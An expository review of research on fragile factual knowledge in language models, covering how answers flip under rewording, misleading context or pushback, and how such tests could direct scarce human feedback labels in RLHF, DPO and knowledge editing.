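# Finding fragile knowledge in language models to decide where human feedback should go

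## What fragile knowledge is and why human correction is rationed

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. In doing so, it picks up facts and also judgements, such as which of two replies people tend to prefer or what a content policy forbids. Some of this knowledge is fragile, meaning that the model gets the answer right by default, but a small change in the wording of the question, the surrounding text or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) makes it answer differently. People can confirm or correct only a small share of these answers, so researchers look for ways to direct human judgement to where it helps most.

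In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model, for example, who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and it correctly answered Marcelo Viana every time. When the prompt also showed other speakers agreeing on Jacob Palis, the model switched to Palis. Across 995 questions that the model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, unanimous wrong answers from other speakers reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. Someone who tested the model on these questions without the other speakers' answers would have found no errors to correct.

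### Wrong, uncertain, fragile, hard to change

These four properties are easy to confuse. The Viana answer was correct and, as far as repeated asking could show, certain, but it was still fragile.

An answer is wrong when it does not match the facts or, in practice, the reference answer in a test set. Uncertainty is the spread of the model's probability over different answers. Researchers often estimate it by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and counting how often the answers agree. More labels would remove part of this uncertainty, called reducible uncertainty. The rest comes from noise or from questions with more than one reading.

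In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked a model each of about 24,000 trivia questions six times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right all six times on 66.0% of the questions, wrong all six times on 30.6%, and inconsistent on the remaining 3.4%. A reviewer who looked only at questions with mixed results would see just that 3.4%. Simhi and colleagues then repeated the questions that had received six correct answers, using changed prompts, most of which were not hostile. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the new answers were wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt began by asking for truthful and accurate responses.

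Larger and newer models show a related weakness. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but its chance of answering correctly rose on some questions and fell on others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, that chance rose by an average of 0.6 points, while the average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 4.9 points. On the worst-hit tenth of those questions, GPT-5.5 lost 12.2 points and Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2.

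Uncertainty predicts this only weakly. When Zhang and colleagues used separate trials for the two measurements, its rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.21, and its correlation with the direction was close to zero. Ambiguity in the question predicted neither. Changes in one model also did not predict changes in another (the mean correlation was 0.00 on two of the benchmarks). Fragility therefore depends on the model as well as the fact, so no single list of fragile facts would work for all models.

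Resistance to change is a separate property. It covers how much deliberate training or editing it takes to give a model a new answer, and whether that answer lasts. The speakers who named Palis changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, so the episode doesn't show how hard it would be to retrain the model. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), some facts edited into a model survived later training and others were lost. The lost facts tended to involve rare terms such as "Lecanorales", and the model often then settled on a more common word of the same kind instead of returning to its original answer. This pattern comes from reading through examples by hand, so the link with rarity is tentative.

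How fragile a model looks also depends on the test. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that typing errors, synonyms and fresh instances of the same problem can all change results, but most such tests also involve other difficulties, such as multi-step reasoning, which obscure the effect of the change. *PROOF* (2026) avoids some of this by holding the fact, the answer options and the correct answer fixed. Even then, a neutral instruction to be concise lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8. Results also depend on how the pressure is worded. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), twelve rewritten versions of a pressure script overturned fewer answers on average than the standard script, by 13 to 29 points across three small models. For one of those models, the individual versions ranged from 22 points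 below the standard script to 8 above it, so a collapse rate measured with a single script is a weak basis for ranking models.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether an answer will break. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a rewording that preserves the task can break an answer that survives a larger change to the network's internal activity. They argue that the direction of the change matters as well as its size, and that the harmful directions depend on the input.

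In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues let seven models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Some willingness to reconsider is healthy, since a model that never changed its answer could not accept a user's correction. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that methods for making answers immune to context could entrench false ones. But users can hardly rely on a model's correct answers if it abandons 97.3% of them. A model that abandons a correct answer has not always been persuaded by the pressure. In *PROOF*, Llama-3-8B lost 72.1% of its correct answers under an appeal to authority but adopted the suggested answer in fewer than 1% of cases. Across the models tested, many of the lost answers became abstentions or other mistakes.

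### What a human label could do

Wrong answers can also be stable or unstable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, even though they had told it to give a date only if it knew. They argue that such guessing persists because of tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

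Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define the opposite case, in which the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors held steady or increased slightly. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence.

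| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Paris as the capital of France, however the question runs (an illustrative case). A label does nothing except confirm the answer. | Greenland's national animal in the test by Simhi and colleagues: polar bear, then Arctic fox. A label can help to stabilise the answer. |
| **Wrong** | Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample (an illustrative case). A label can repair the answer, provided that somebody thinks to check it. | The three birthdays that Kalai and colleagues received. A label can repair the answer with the true date, or teach the model to admit that it does not know. |

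When a model's answer is right but unstable, a reviewer who sees only the plain question will mark it correct. The label is useful when it comes with the version of the question that the model gets wrong, because training can then use both. Kalai's date of birth raises a different problem, which is reach, or the number of future answers that a single correction affects. A model can't infer anyone else's date of birth from Kalai's, so correcting it only helps with questions about that one person.

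### How training stores knowledge and how labels alter it

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pre-training adjusts the model's billions of weights until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. The model contains no table of facts, so it "knows" that Viana held the office if its weights make his name probable after the relevant words. The same weights affect many other answers, so a correction can spread. The ripple effect is the change that correcting one fact should cause, or wrongly causes, in other answers.

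A human label is a single human judgement: a choice between two replies, a verdict of right or wrong, or a corrected answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of choices between replies. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model gave only Jacob Zuma's name. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and that reply was chosen. The label records the choice but not the reason, which could have been the name, the fuller answer or the advice.

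Annotators may have no settled reason for their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More such labels would not necessarily bring a model closer to what people want.

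Preference training turns choices into changes of the weights. It usually begins after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Writing such answers is slow, and most people find it easier to compare two replies than to compose an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

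P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

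The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization, which keeps each step small. A penalty, whose strength τ the developers set, keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the model may drift towards replies that exploit flaws in the reward model and that no person would like.

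Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. The objective just described, reward minus penalty, has an exact solution: the best model gives a reply y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ), where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

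P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(τ · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]).

Every quantity on the right side of the formula comes from the language model. DPO can therefore adjust the model's weights directly to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its starting probability. Liu and colleagues point out that the method relies on the formula's assumption that one score per reply can represent what people prefer.

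All these procedures are forms of fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights and may unintentionally disturb other knowledge. A knowledge edit is a small, direct change to the weights meant to replace one fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one editing method, ROME, as treating part of a layer as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. The key k represents the subject of the fact, and the layer's weight matrix W turns it into the value Wk. The edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, where abᵀ is a matrix of the simplest kind (rank one), so that the same key returns the new value. The usual tests check that the edited question and its paraphrases get the new answer and that unrelated questions keep their old answers.

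*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with knowledge editing on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With damage to unrelated knowledge held roughly equal, fine-tuning taught the models the original wording of a fact, but the change carried over to other wordings much less well than an edit did.

### Scarce labels and the loop around them

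On one of those models, an edit took about 8.7 seconds of computing on a single processor. Finding the correct content for an edit can take far longer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, one preference label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project over roughly nine months. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a cost of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-annotated example, which it puts well above the cost of the computing needed to train on that example.

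Simple verdicts cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28. At Skywork's prices, a million comparisons would cost $100,000 to $700,000, which a large laboratory can afford.

Expert time is harder to buy. To build their test set, Xu and colleagues had three experts independently check every related question. The experts approved nearly eight questions for each of 2,000 facts, which took about 47,000 verdicts, not counting those on the questions they rejected. Privacy further limits who can annotate. *RLTHF* (2025) notes that a company that fine-tunes models for clients may not be allowed to see all of a client's data. In that case, it can't send the restricted data to outside annotators either.

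Rationing labels sensibly involves five steps, which then repeat:

1. Locate the answers that break under small changes, and the confident errors that do not.
2. Select some of them for review by ranking the candidates on a number, the selection score.
3. Ask a person for the label, in a form that the person can answer reliably.
4. Write the result back into the model, through fine-tuning or a knowledge edit.
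5. Measure what changed, including ripple effects, and work out the label efficiency, which is the improvement gained per human label compared with labels chosen at random.

The first step often finds a region, a word with two meanings in this field. A region of subject matter is a group of related questions. One model that Xu and colleagues tested named Belfast in every sample as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a certain railway began. But when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. The county is a neighbour fact of the railway answer, meaning a fact linked to it as a prerequisite, implication or related detail, and the weakness lay in the group as a whole. A region of the network is a set of layers, neurons or directions among the weights. A group of related questions need not correspond to any clearly defined set of neurons, so finding a region in one sense does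 not locate it in the other.

The methods for these steps come from separate lines of research. Most methods for the first step come from robustness testing, those for the second from active learning (the study of which examples are worth labelling), and those for the fourth from preference training and knowledge editing. No published study appears to run the whole loop on factual knowledge with real people making the corrections. A gain at one step is therefore evidence only about that step, and experiments still need to test whether it carries through to the next.

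## Finding fragile knowledge by questioning the model

Anyone who can send questions to a model can look for fragile knowledge in it, even if the developer keeps the weights private. The mildest test repeats the question. Harsher tests reword it, ask about related facts, put misleading text before it, or tell the model that its answer was wrong. These tests expose fragile answers that repetition misses, but they usually require someone to supply verified answers for comparison.

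### Asking the same question again

Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common one. If a tester asks a question 30 times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and 27 replies name the same person, the self-consistency is 0.9. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but does need to compare replies by meaning rather than exact wording, since "Viana" and "It was the mathematician Marcelo Viana" are the same answer.

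Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, dealt with this by grouping replies by meaning. A language model compares the replies in pairs and puts two in the same group when each implies the other. With p_c as the share of replies in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Ten replies that all mean the same thing score 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the score is 0.80. Ten replies with ten different meanings score 2.30, the maximum for ten replies. A high score identifies questions for which the model makes up a new answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

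Semantic entropy is low for errors that the model repeats, and also for fragile right answers. In the pilot study by Xu and colleagues, all 30 replies to each question had been correct, so semantic entropy was essentially zero, yet other speakers overturned most of the model's answers. More samples would not have helped much, because the weakness appeared only when something besides the random choice of words changed. Thirty correct replies are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, since a model that errs one time in ten has about a 4% chance of producing them.

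### Rewording the question

A rewording test gives a model several versions of a question that all have the same correct answer. The score is the accuracy lost between the original and altered versions or, for a single question, the share of versions the model gets right. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to eight standard benchmarks. Its software adds typos, splits or merges words, pads the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, inserts personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases the question. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and three experts checked the changes most likely to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the crucial information.

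Word-level changes such as typing errors lowered scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5. Both models have since had successors, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Padding lowered scores by 21.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.8% for GPT-5. Each figure compares the score on the clean questions with the score under the worst-performing change of its kind. The worst of several noisy results will usually fall below the baseline even when the changes have no effect, so the figures overstate the effect of a typical typing error.

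Paraphrasing lowered scores the least, by 1.2% or less for every model except GPT-5 (5.7%). GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that standardised machine phrasing may make a question easier. If so, machine paraphrasing, the most convenient way to reword thousands of questions, is also the most likely to miss fragile answers.

A low score on altered questions can also mean that the questions are hard. To separate the two, *Brittlebench* splits the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, over all questions and all versions. Then

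Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where V_item is the variance between the questions' average scores and V_prompt is the average variance among versions of the same question. Suppose that a model answers six of ten questions correctly in every version, two wrongly in every version, and two correctly in half the versions. Overall accuracy is 0.7, so Var(Y) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two unstable questions have a variance of 0.25 each and the other eight have none, which makes V_prompt 0.05. Wording then accounts for 0.05/0.21, or 24%, of the variance.

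In the real results, that share reached half for one model. Each version ran only once, so some of it may be sampling randomness, and Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound.

For deciding what to review, the useful quantity is the variance of a single question, which is p(1 − p) if the model gets a share p of the reworded versions right. But p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 both give 0.09, so a mostly right answer and a mostly wrong one look equally fragile. Rewording a question also tests the same fact every time, so it could not have exposed the gap in what the model knew about Belfast, Maine.

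### Asking about neighbour facts

Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), the score that Xu and colleagues propose, looks for gaps of this sort. The tester asks the target question many times, asks each neighbour question several times, and records how often the model is right. If p* is the correctness rate on the target and p₁ to p_m are the rates on its m neighbours, then

NCB = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m).

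The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' rates. If the model always gets the target right and the four neighbours' rates are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the product of those rates is 0.09 and NCB is its fourth root, 0.55. If all four rates were 0.9, NCB would be 0.9. The ordinary average of the uneven rates is higher, at 0.65, because low rates affect it less. A single neighbour that the model never gets right makes NCB zero, so one badly written neighbour question could send a sound fact to the top of a review list.

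The reasoning behind the score is loosely Bayesian. Suppose that a correct answer comes either from connected knowledge or from an isolated memory. With connected knowledge, the model should get nearly all the neighbours right. With an isolated memory, it does little better than guess. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds of connected knowledge = [P(neighbours right | connected) / P(neighbours right | isolated)] × prior odds.

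If the neighbours were all yes/no questions and guesses were right half the time, eight correct answers would multiply the odds by up to 256, and two would multiply them by up to 4. NCB is 1.0 in both cases because taking the m-th root cancels the effect of the number of neighbours. This makes facts with different numbers of neighbours comparable, but it discards the extra evidence that more correct answers provide. The derivation also assumes that the neighbour answers are independent given the state. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when the questions overlap heavily.

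Their 2,000 facts come from existing test sets and cover science, the arts, social science and sport. None of them changes over time, because an outdated answer might otherwise look like a fragile one. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote three kinds of neighbour question: yes/no questions about an attribute of the correct answer, yes/no questions about something that must follow from it, and multiple-choice questions that place the correct answer among similar candidates. Every question had to name its subject in full, so that the model could answer it without seeing the target. A separate run of a language model tried each question blind, and Gemini-2.5-Flash checked the remaining questions with a web search. A question entered the final set only if at least two of the three experts approved it. Each fact has 7.84 neighbours on average.

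The tested models answered each target 30 times and each neighbour 10 times, or about 108 samples per fact. Xu and colleagues then took only the targets that a model had answered correctly all 30 times, ranked them by NCB, and exposed the model to misleading statements from other speakers. Sampling the target repeatedly could not have detected any difference between targets with high and low NCB in this set.

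| Model | Accuracy lost, lowest 35% by NCB | Accuracy lost, highest 35% by NCB | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 233 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 250 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% | 161 |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 215 |

The losses are percentages of each group's starting accuracy. Qwen3's low-scoring group, for example, fell from 99.4% to 70.8%. Low-scoring answers lost more accuracy than high-scoring ones in all four models, and the gap persisted across versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't look specific to one model. Still, NCB separates fragile answers from stable ones only moderately well. In Qwen3, about 29 of every hundred low-scoring answers would break under this pressure, compared with about 18 of every hundred high-scoring answers.

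The extremes of the ranking might separate fragile from stable knowledge better. Qwen3 lost 51.0% of its accuracy on the lowest-scoring 5% of questions and 12.3% on the highest-scoring 5%. But each group has only 36 questions, and Qwen3-Thinking's losses were 17.0% and 13.1%, a smaller gap than between its broader groups. Qwen3-Thinking also declined to answer more often on low-scoring facts, and the accuracy measure excludes refusals. Its 22.6% loss therefore leaves out some of the correct answers it stopped giving.

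The scores may partly reflect how obscure the facts are. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions for popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for high-scoring questions and about 4 for low-scoring ones, which it also rated as harder. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has memorised obscure facts in isolation. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate isolated memorisation from obscurity alone. If popularity alone sorted the facts nearly as well, a single rating per question would replace 108 samples.

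### Putting misleading text in front of the question

The interference in these experiments can be used as a test by itself. The test adds a misleading passage to the question and measures how much accuracy the model loses. In some versions, other speakers answer before the model does. In others, the passage cites a source, which ranges from a friend to an academic paper. In both, the passage may directly support a wrong candidate answer or only state true facts about it.

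True statements in a prompt can be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. One model correctly named Queen Emma as the co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii in every sample, but answered no when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. When Xu and colleagues added a single exchange to the prompt correctly confirming that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the co-founder instead. Nothing in the prompt contradicted its original answer, so the change can't be a reasonable response to new evidence.

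The effect of a false claim depends on how many speakers make it. When all the other speakers named the wrong candidate, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% on facts with low NCB and from 98% to 81% on facts with high NCB. When one of six speakers was correct, accuracy was much higher in both groups, regardless of that speaker's place in the sequence. In the pilot study, which used a different selection of questions, unanimous wrong answers lowered the same model's accuracy to 33.8%, so these figures shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of the model.

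Prompting the model to reconsider recovers some of the lost answers. This follow-up cut Qwen3's loss on low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%, and it helped in nearly every other setting. Reasoning step by step before answering was less reliable, and it raised Qwen3's loss on high-scoring facts with misleading sources from 14.6% to 33.9%. A flip that disappears when the model is prompted to reconsider probably needs a human label less urgently than one that stays.

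Each fact in these tests came with only one prepared wrong answer, and a model that keeps its answer when offered Queen Victoria might change it when offered another name. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a loop that searches for an effective edit. A helper model divides the prompt into parts and proposes an edit meant to change the target model's answer, or in other cases to leave it unchanged. The target model then answers the original and the edited prompt. If the edit doesn't have the intended effect, the helper receives the failed attempt and revises it, until an edit works or the loop drops the example. The revisions are necessary because the helper often misjudges which edits will change the target model's answer.

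Zeng and colleagues staged an example by hand that shows how small an effective edit can be. In the question, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, and the model must give their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. The researchers added a remark in brackets that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds, one pound below the correct 498. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. This example tests arithmetic and the handling of a contradiction more than stored knowledge, and one could argue that 622 is a fair answer to the edited question. Any test that counts changed answers has the same problem, because an edit that supplies new information may change the answer for good reason.

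Zeng and colleagues measure the effect as a flip rate. The model answers each prompt K times, and with a_i for the answers to the original and b_j for the answers to the edited version,

flip rate = (1/K²) × (number of pairs i, j in which a_i ≠ b_j).

If all ten answers to the original prompt are 623 and nine of the ten answers to the edited prompt are 622, the flip rate is 0.9. This calculation doesn't use a reference answer. The rate needs a baseline, though, because a model that splits evenly between two answers, whatever the prompt, gets a flip rate of 0.5 from an edit that has no effect. Comparing two batches of answers, both to the original prompt, would show how much disagreement to subtract.

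A flip may also mean less when it comes from a search. Given enough attempts, a helper model could perhaps overturn almost anything, so finding an edit that works would reveal little about a particular fact. The number of revisions needed, or how mild the successful edit was, would be more informative. Zeng and colleagues had no reason to rank facts this way because they wanted training examples, for which edits with and without an effect are both useful.

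### Telling the model that it is wrong

The simplest test is to let the model answer and then dispute the answer without giving a reason. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) applied this test to an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts the main product of a chemical reaction. They had trained the model in three stages, first on explanations by a larger model, then on its own verified answers, and finally by DPO on pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. Its accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 31.0% after the first stage to 42.8% after the third.

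After each first answer, right or wrong, the researchers sent one of several follow-ups. When asked neutrally to review its answer, the model dropped 3–6% of its correct answers. When told that its answer was wrong, it dropped 22–32% of its correct answers, depending on the training stage, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. If 41 of 100 answers were right, as they were after a neutral review at the third stage, telling the model that all 100 were wrong would make it drop 9 to 13 right answers and correct 3 or 4 wrong ones.

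Pushback rarely brought out the right answer, so anyone using it to catch confident errors would still need a person to supply the correction. The correct answers that the model dropped do show where its knowledge is fragile, though in ordinary conversation a user's objection carries some information. In this experiment the objections were unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so dropping correct answers was purely harmful.

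Training made the damage worse. After the first stage, the model's accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower when it was told its answer was wrong than when it was given the neutral review. After the third stage, the difference was 9.2 points. The loss grew partly because the model had more correct answers to lose, but it also grew as a share of accuracy, from 13% to 22%. Over the same stages, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 13 points, while the share of reactions it could solve at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably giving answers that the model could already reach sometimes. Repeated sampling would show this as growing certainty, even though pushback was becoming more effective.

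Aneesh and colleagues tested one model on one task and trained each version once. Predicting reactions is also closer to a skill than to recalling facts. Their result still fits what Nikeghbal and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, except that the chemistry model changed correct answers without being shown any argument.

### Doing without verified answers

NCB may use more human effort than it saves, because it needs a verified answer for the target and for every neighbour. Xu and colleagues needed about 23 expert verdicts per fact before anyone reviewed the model's answers. Once the target's answer has been verified, there is little reason to ask a person for it again. Reviewers can still use the score to find known facts that need reinforcement, but not to decide which unknown answers to look up.

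The objection is less serious because the verified questions can be reused to test later models, and fragile facts differ enough between models to make repeated testing worthwhile. The neighbourhoods could also be smaller. When Xu and colleagues kept a random 20% of the neighbours, or about two per fact, high-scoring facts still held up better than low-scoring ones. With two neighbours, each fact would need only about 50 samples and six expert verdicts.

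Where no verified answers exist, each test has a version that compares the model's answers only with one another.

| Test | Score with verified answers | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Share of correct replies | Semantic entropy |
| Rewording | Share of versions answered correctly | Share of pairs of versions with different answers |
| Neighbour facts | NCB | Contradictions between the target answer and the neighbour answers |
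| Misleading text | Accuracy lost | Flip rate |
| Pushback | Correct answers dropped, wrong ones corrected | Share of answers changed |

The versions in the right-hand column show that an answer changed, but not whether the original answer was correct. This may be acceptable when choosing what a person should review, because the person's label then supplies that information. Most of these versions still miss confident errors that never change.

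Looking for contradictions seems the most promising replacement for NCB. The railway question includes the fact that the starting point is in Waldo County. If a model answers "Belfast" but then answers "no" when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, a tester can see the contradiction without knowing any geography. A program could treat the model's most common answer as provisionally true, have another model write questions whose answers follow from it, and count how often the first model's replies conflict with it. This would also catch confident errors that conflict with the model's other answers. It would miss errors that are consistent with each other, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital and also placing the parliament there. The results for NCB may not apply to this method, because Xu and colleagues scored neighbours against verified answers. How well contradictions alone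 would sort the same facts is unknown.

Asking the model which of its answers are fragile would take even less work. Zeng and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including whether a given edit would change its answer. They subtracted the score of a simple predictor that knows only the model's overall tendencies, so 0 means no insight into individual cases and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models scored 0.147. In the example with the weights, GPT-5.5 and Gemini both predicted that the misleading remark would not change their answer, but it did in nearly every trial.

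Further training improved these predictions in three open-weight models, but the improvement doesn't appear to depend on a model's special access to itself. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's flips better than the trained Llama model did, although in another pair, self-prediction did have an advantage. A separate, inexpensive model might therefore help guess which answers are worth testing. With ten samples per prompt, measuring a flip rate takes twenty answers from the tested model, whereas a prediction takes one. However, the predictions measured so far are not accurate enough to replace the measurement.

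## Finding fragile knowledge inside the network

Anyone with a model's weights can examine the calculation behind an answer as well as the answer itself. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers look for fragile knowledge by classifying these activations, by calculating how much a small change to them or to the weights would affect the answer, and by overwriting some of them to see what happens. So far, these methods have been better at finding weak spots in the network than at predicting which facts the model will stop getting right.

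### Truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To train one, researchers run labelled statements through the model, record one layer's activations h at the last token, and fit the classifier to the labels without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum w·h + b and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive.

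Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this separation of true from false survives superficial changes to the text. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranged the words into Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, since an old probe might fail on altered text only because it had learned some quirk of the original wording. If a new probe also fails, the activations themselves probably separate true from false less clearly.

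Haller and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.96 or above. The AUC fell as the alterations raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They use perplexity as a stand-in for distance from the training data, and report how steeply the AUC falls as perplexity rises.

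| Model | Slope, simple statements | Slope, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. The largest Llama had by far the steepest fall, while the two Gemma models showed no clear fall on exam questions. But when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was correct, and used the probability of that answer as the score, the larger ones had slightly smaller falls.

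The slopes are useful for comparing models but don't show how much accuracy a probe lost. Each slope divides the fall in AUC by the rise in perplexity, so a model whose perplexity rises less on altered text could have a steeper slope from the same fall in AUC. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer using the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. Some of the information may have moved to another layer instead of disappearing.

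The slope was steeper on exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly (−0.67) than on the full set (−0.53), so knowing the answer didn't prevent the decline. Subject matter made more difference. AUC held up well in sociology and marketing, but in world history it started high and fell sharply. Familiarity with the text didn't explain these differences, since some subjects with low perplexity were among the weakest. A reviewer therefore couldn't find the weak subjects just by looking for topics that the training data rarely covers.

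Haller and colleagues' results suggest that truth probes may not be a reliable way to catch confident errors, which would require the activations to mark a statement as false while the model kept asserting it. Their probes had a higher AUC on the questions that the model answered correctly than on the full set, so they worked less well on the ones it got wrong, where a reviewer would need them most.

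In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of the facts the same and added statements to the prompt that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some were familiar from fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names that the models had probably never seen, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The researchers put 100 of these statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of facts that a model accepted without the added statements but not with them.

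Across 21 open-weight models, the median retraction rate for the locations of cities was 0.51 to 0.53 with made-up names and 0.17 to 0.27 with fictional ones. For word definitions, the ranges were 0.49 to 0.67 and 0.29 to 0.34. The familiarity of the added statements therefore helps predict which contexts lead to retractions, but not which facts are fragile. The retracted facts often involved obscure words, technical terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio. These patterns are tentative because they come from an exploratory analysis in which a language model suggested the themes.

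Dies and colleagues repeated the test with a linear probe. They retrained it with the added statements labelled as true, then measured the share of real facts it no longer classified as true. That share stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical facts and 0.08 for word definitions.

Extra text in a prompt can change the activations for the fact, while retraining a probe moves only the dividing line. The two tests therefore don't show that the model's internal knowledge is stable and only its answers change. Applying the original probe to activations recorded with the 100 statements in the prompt would be a fairer comparison.

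### How small a change flips an answer

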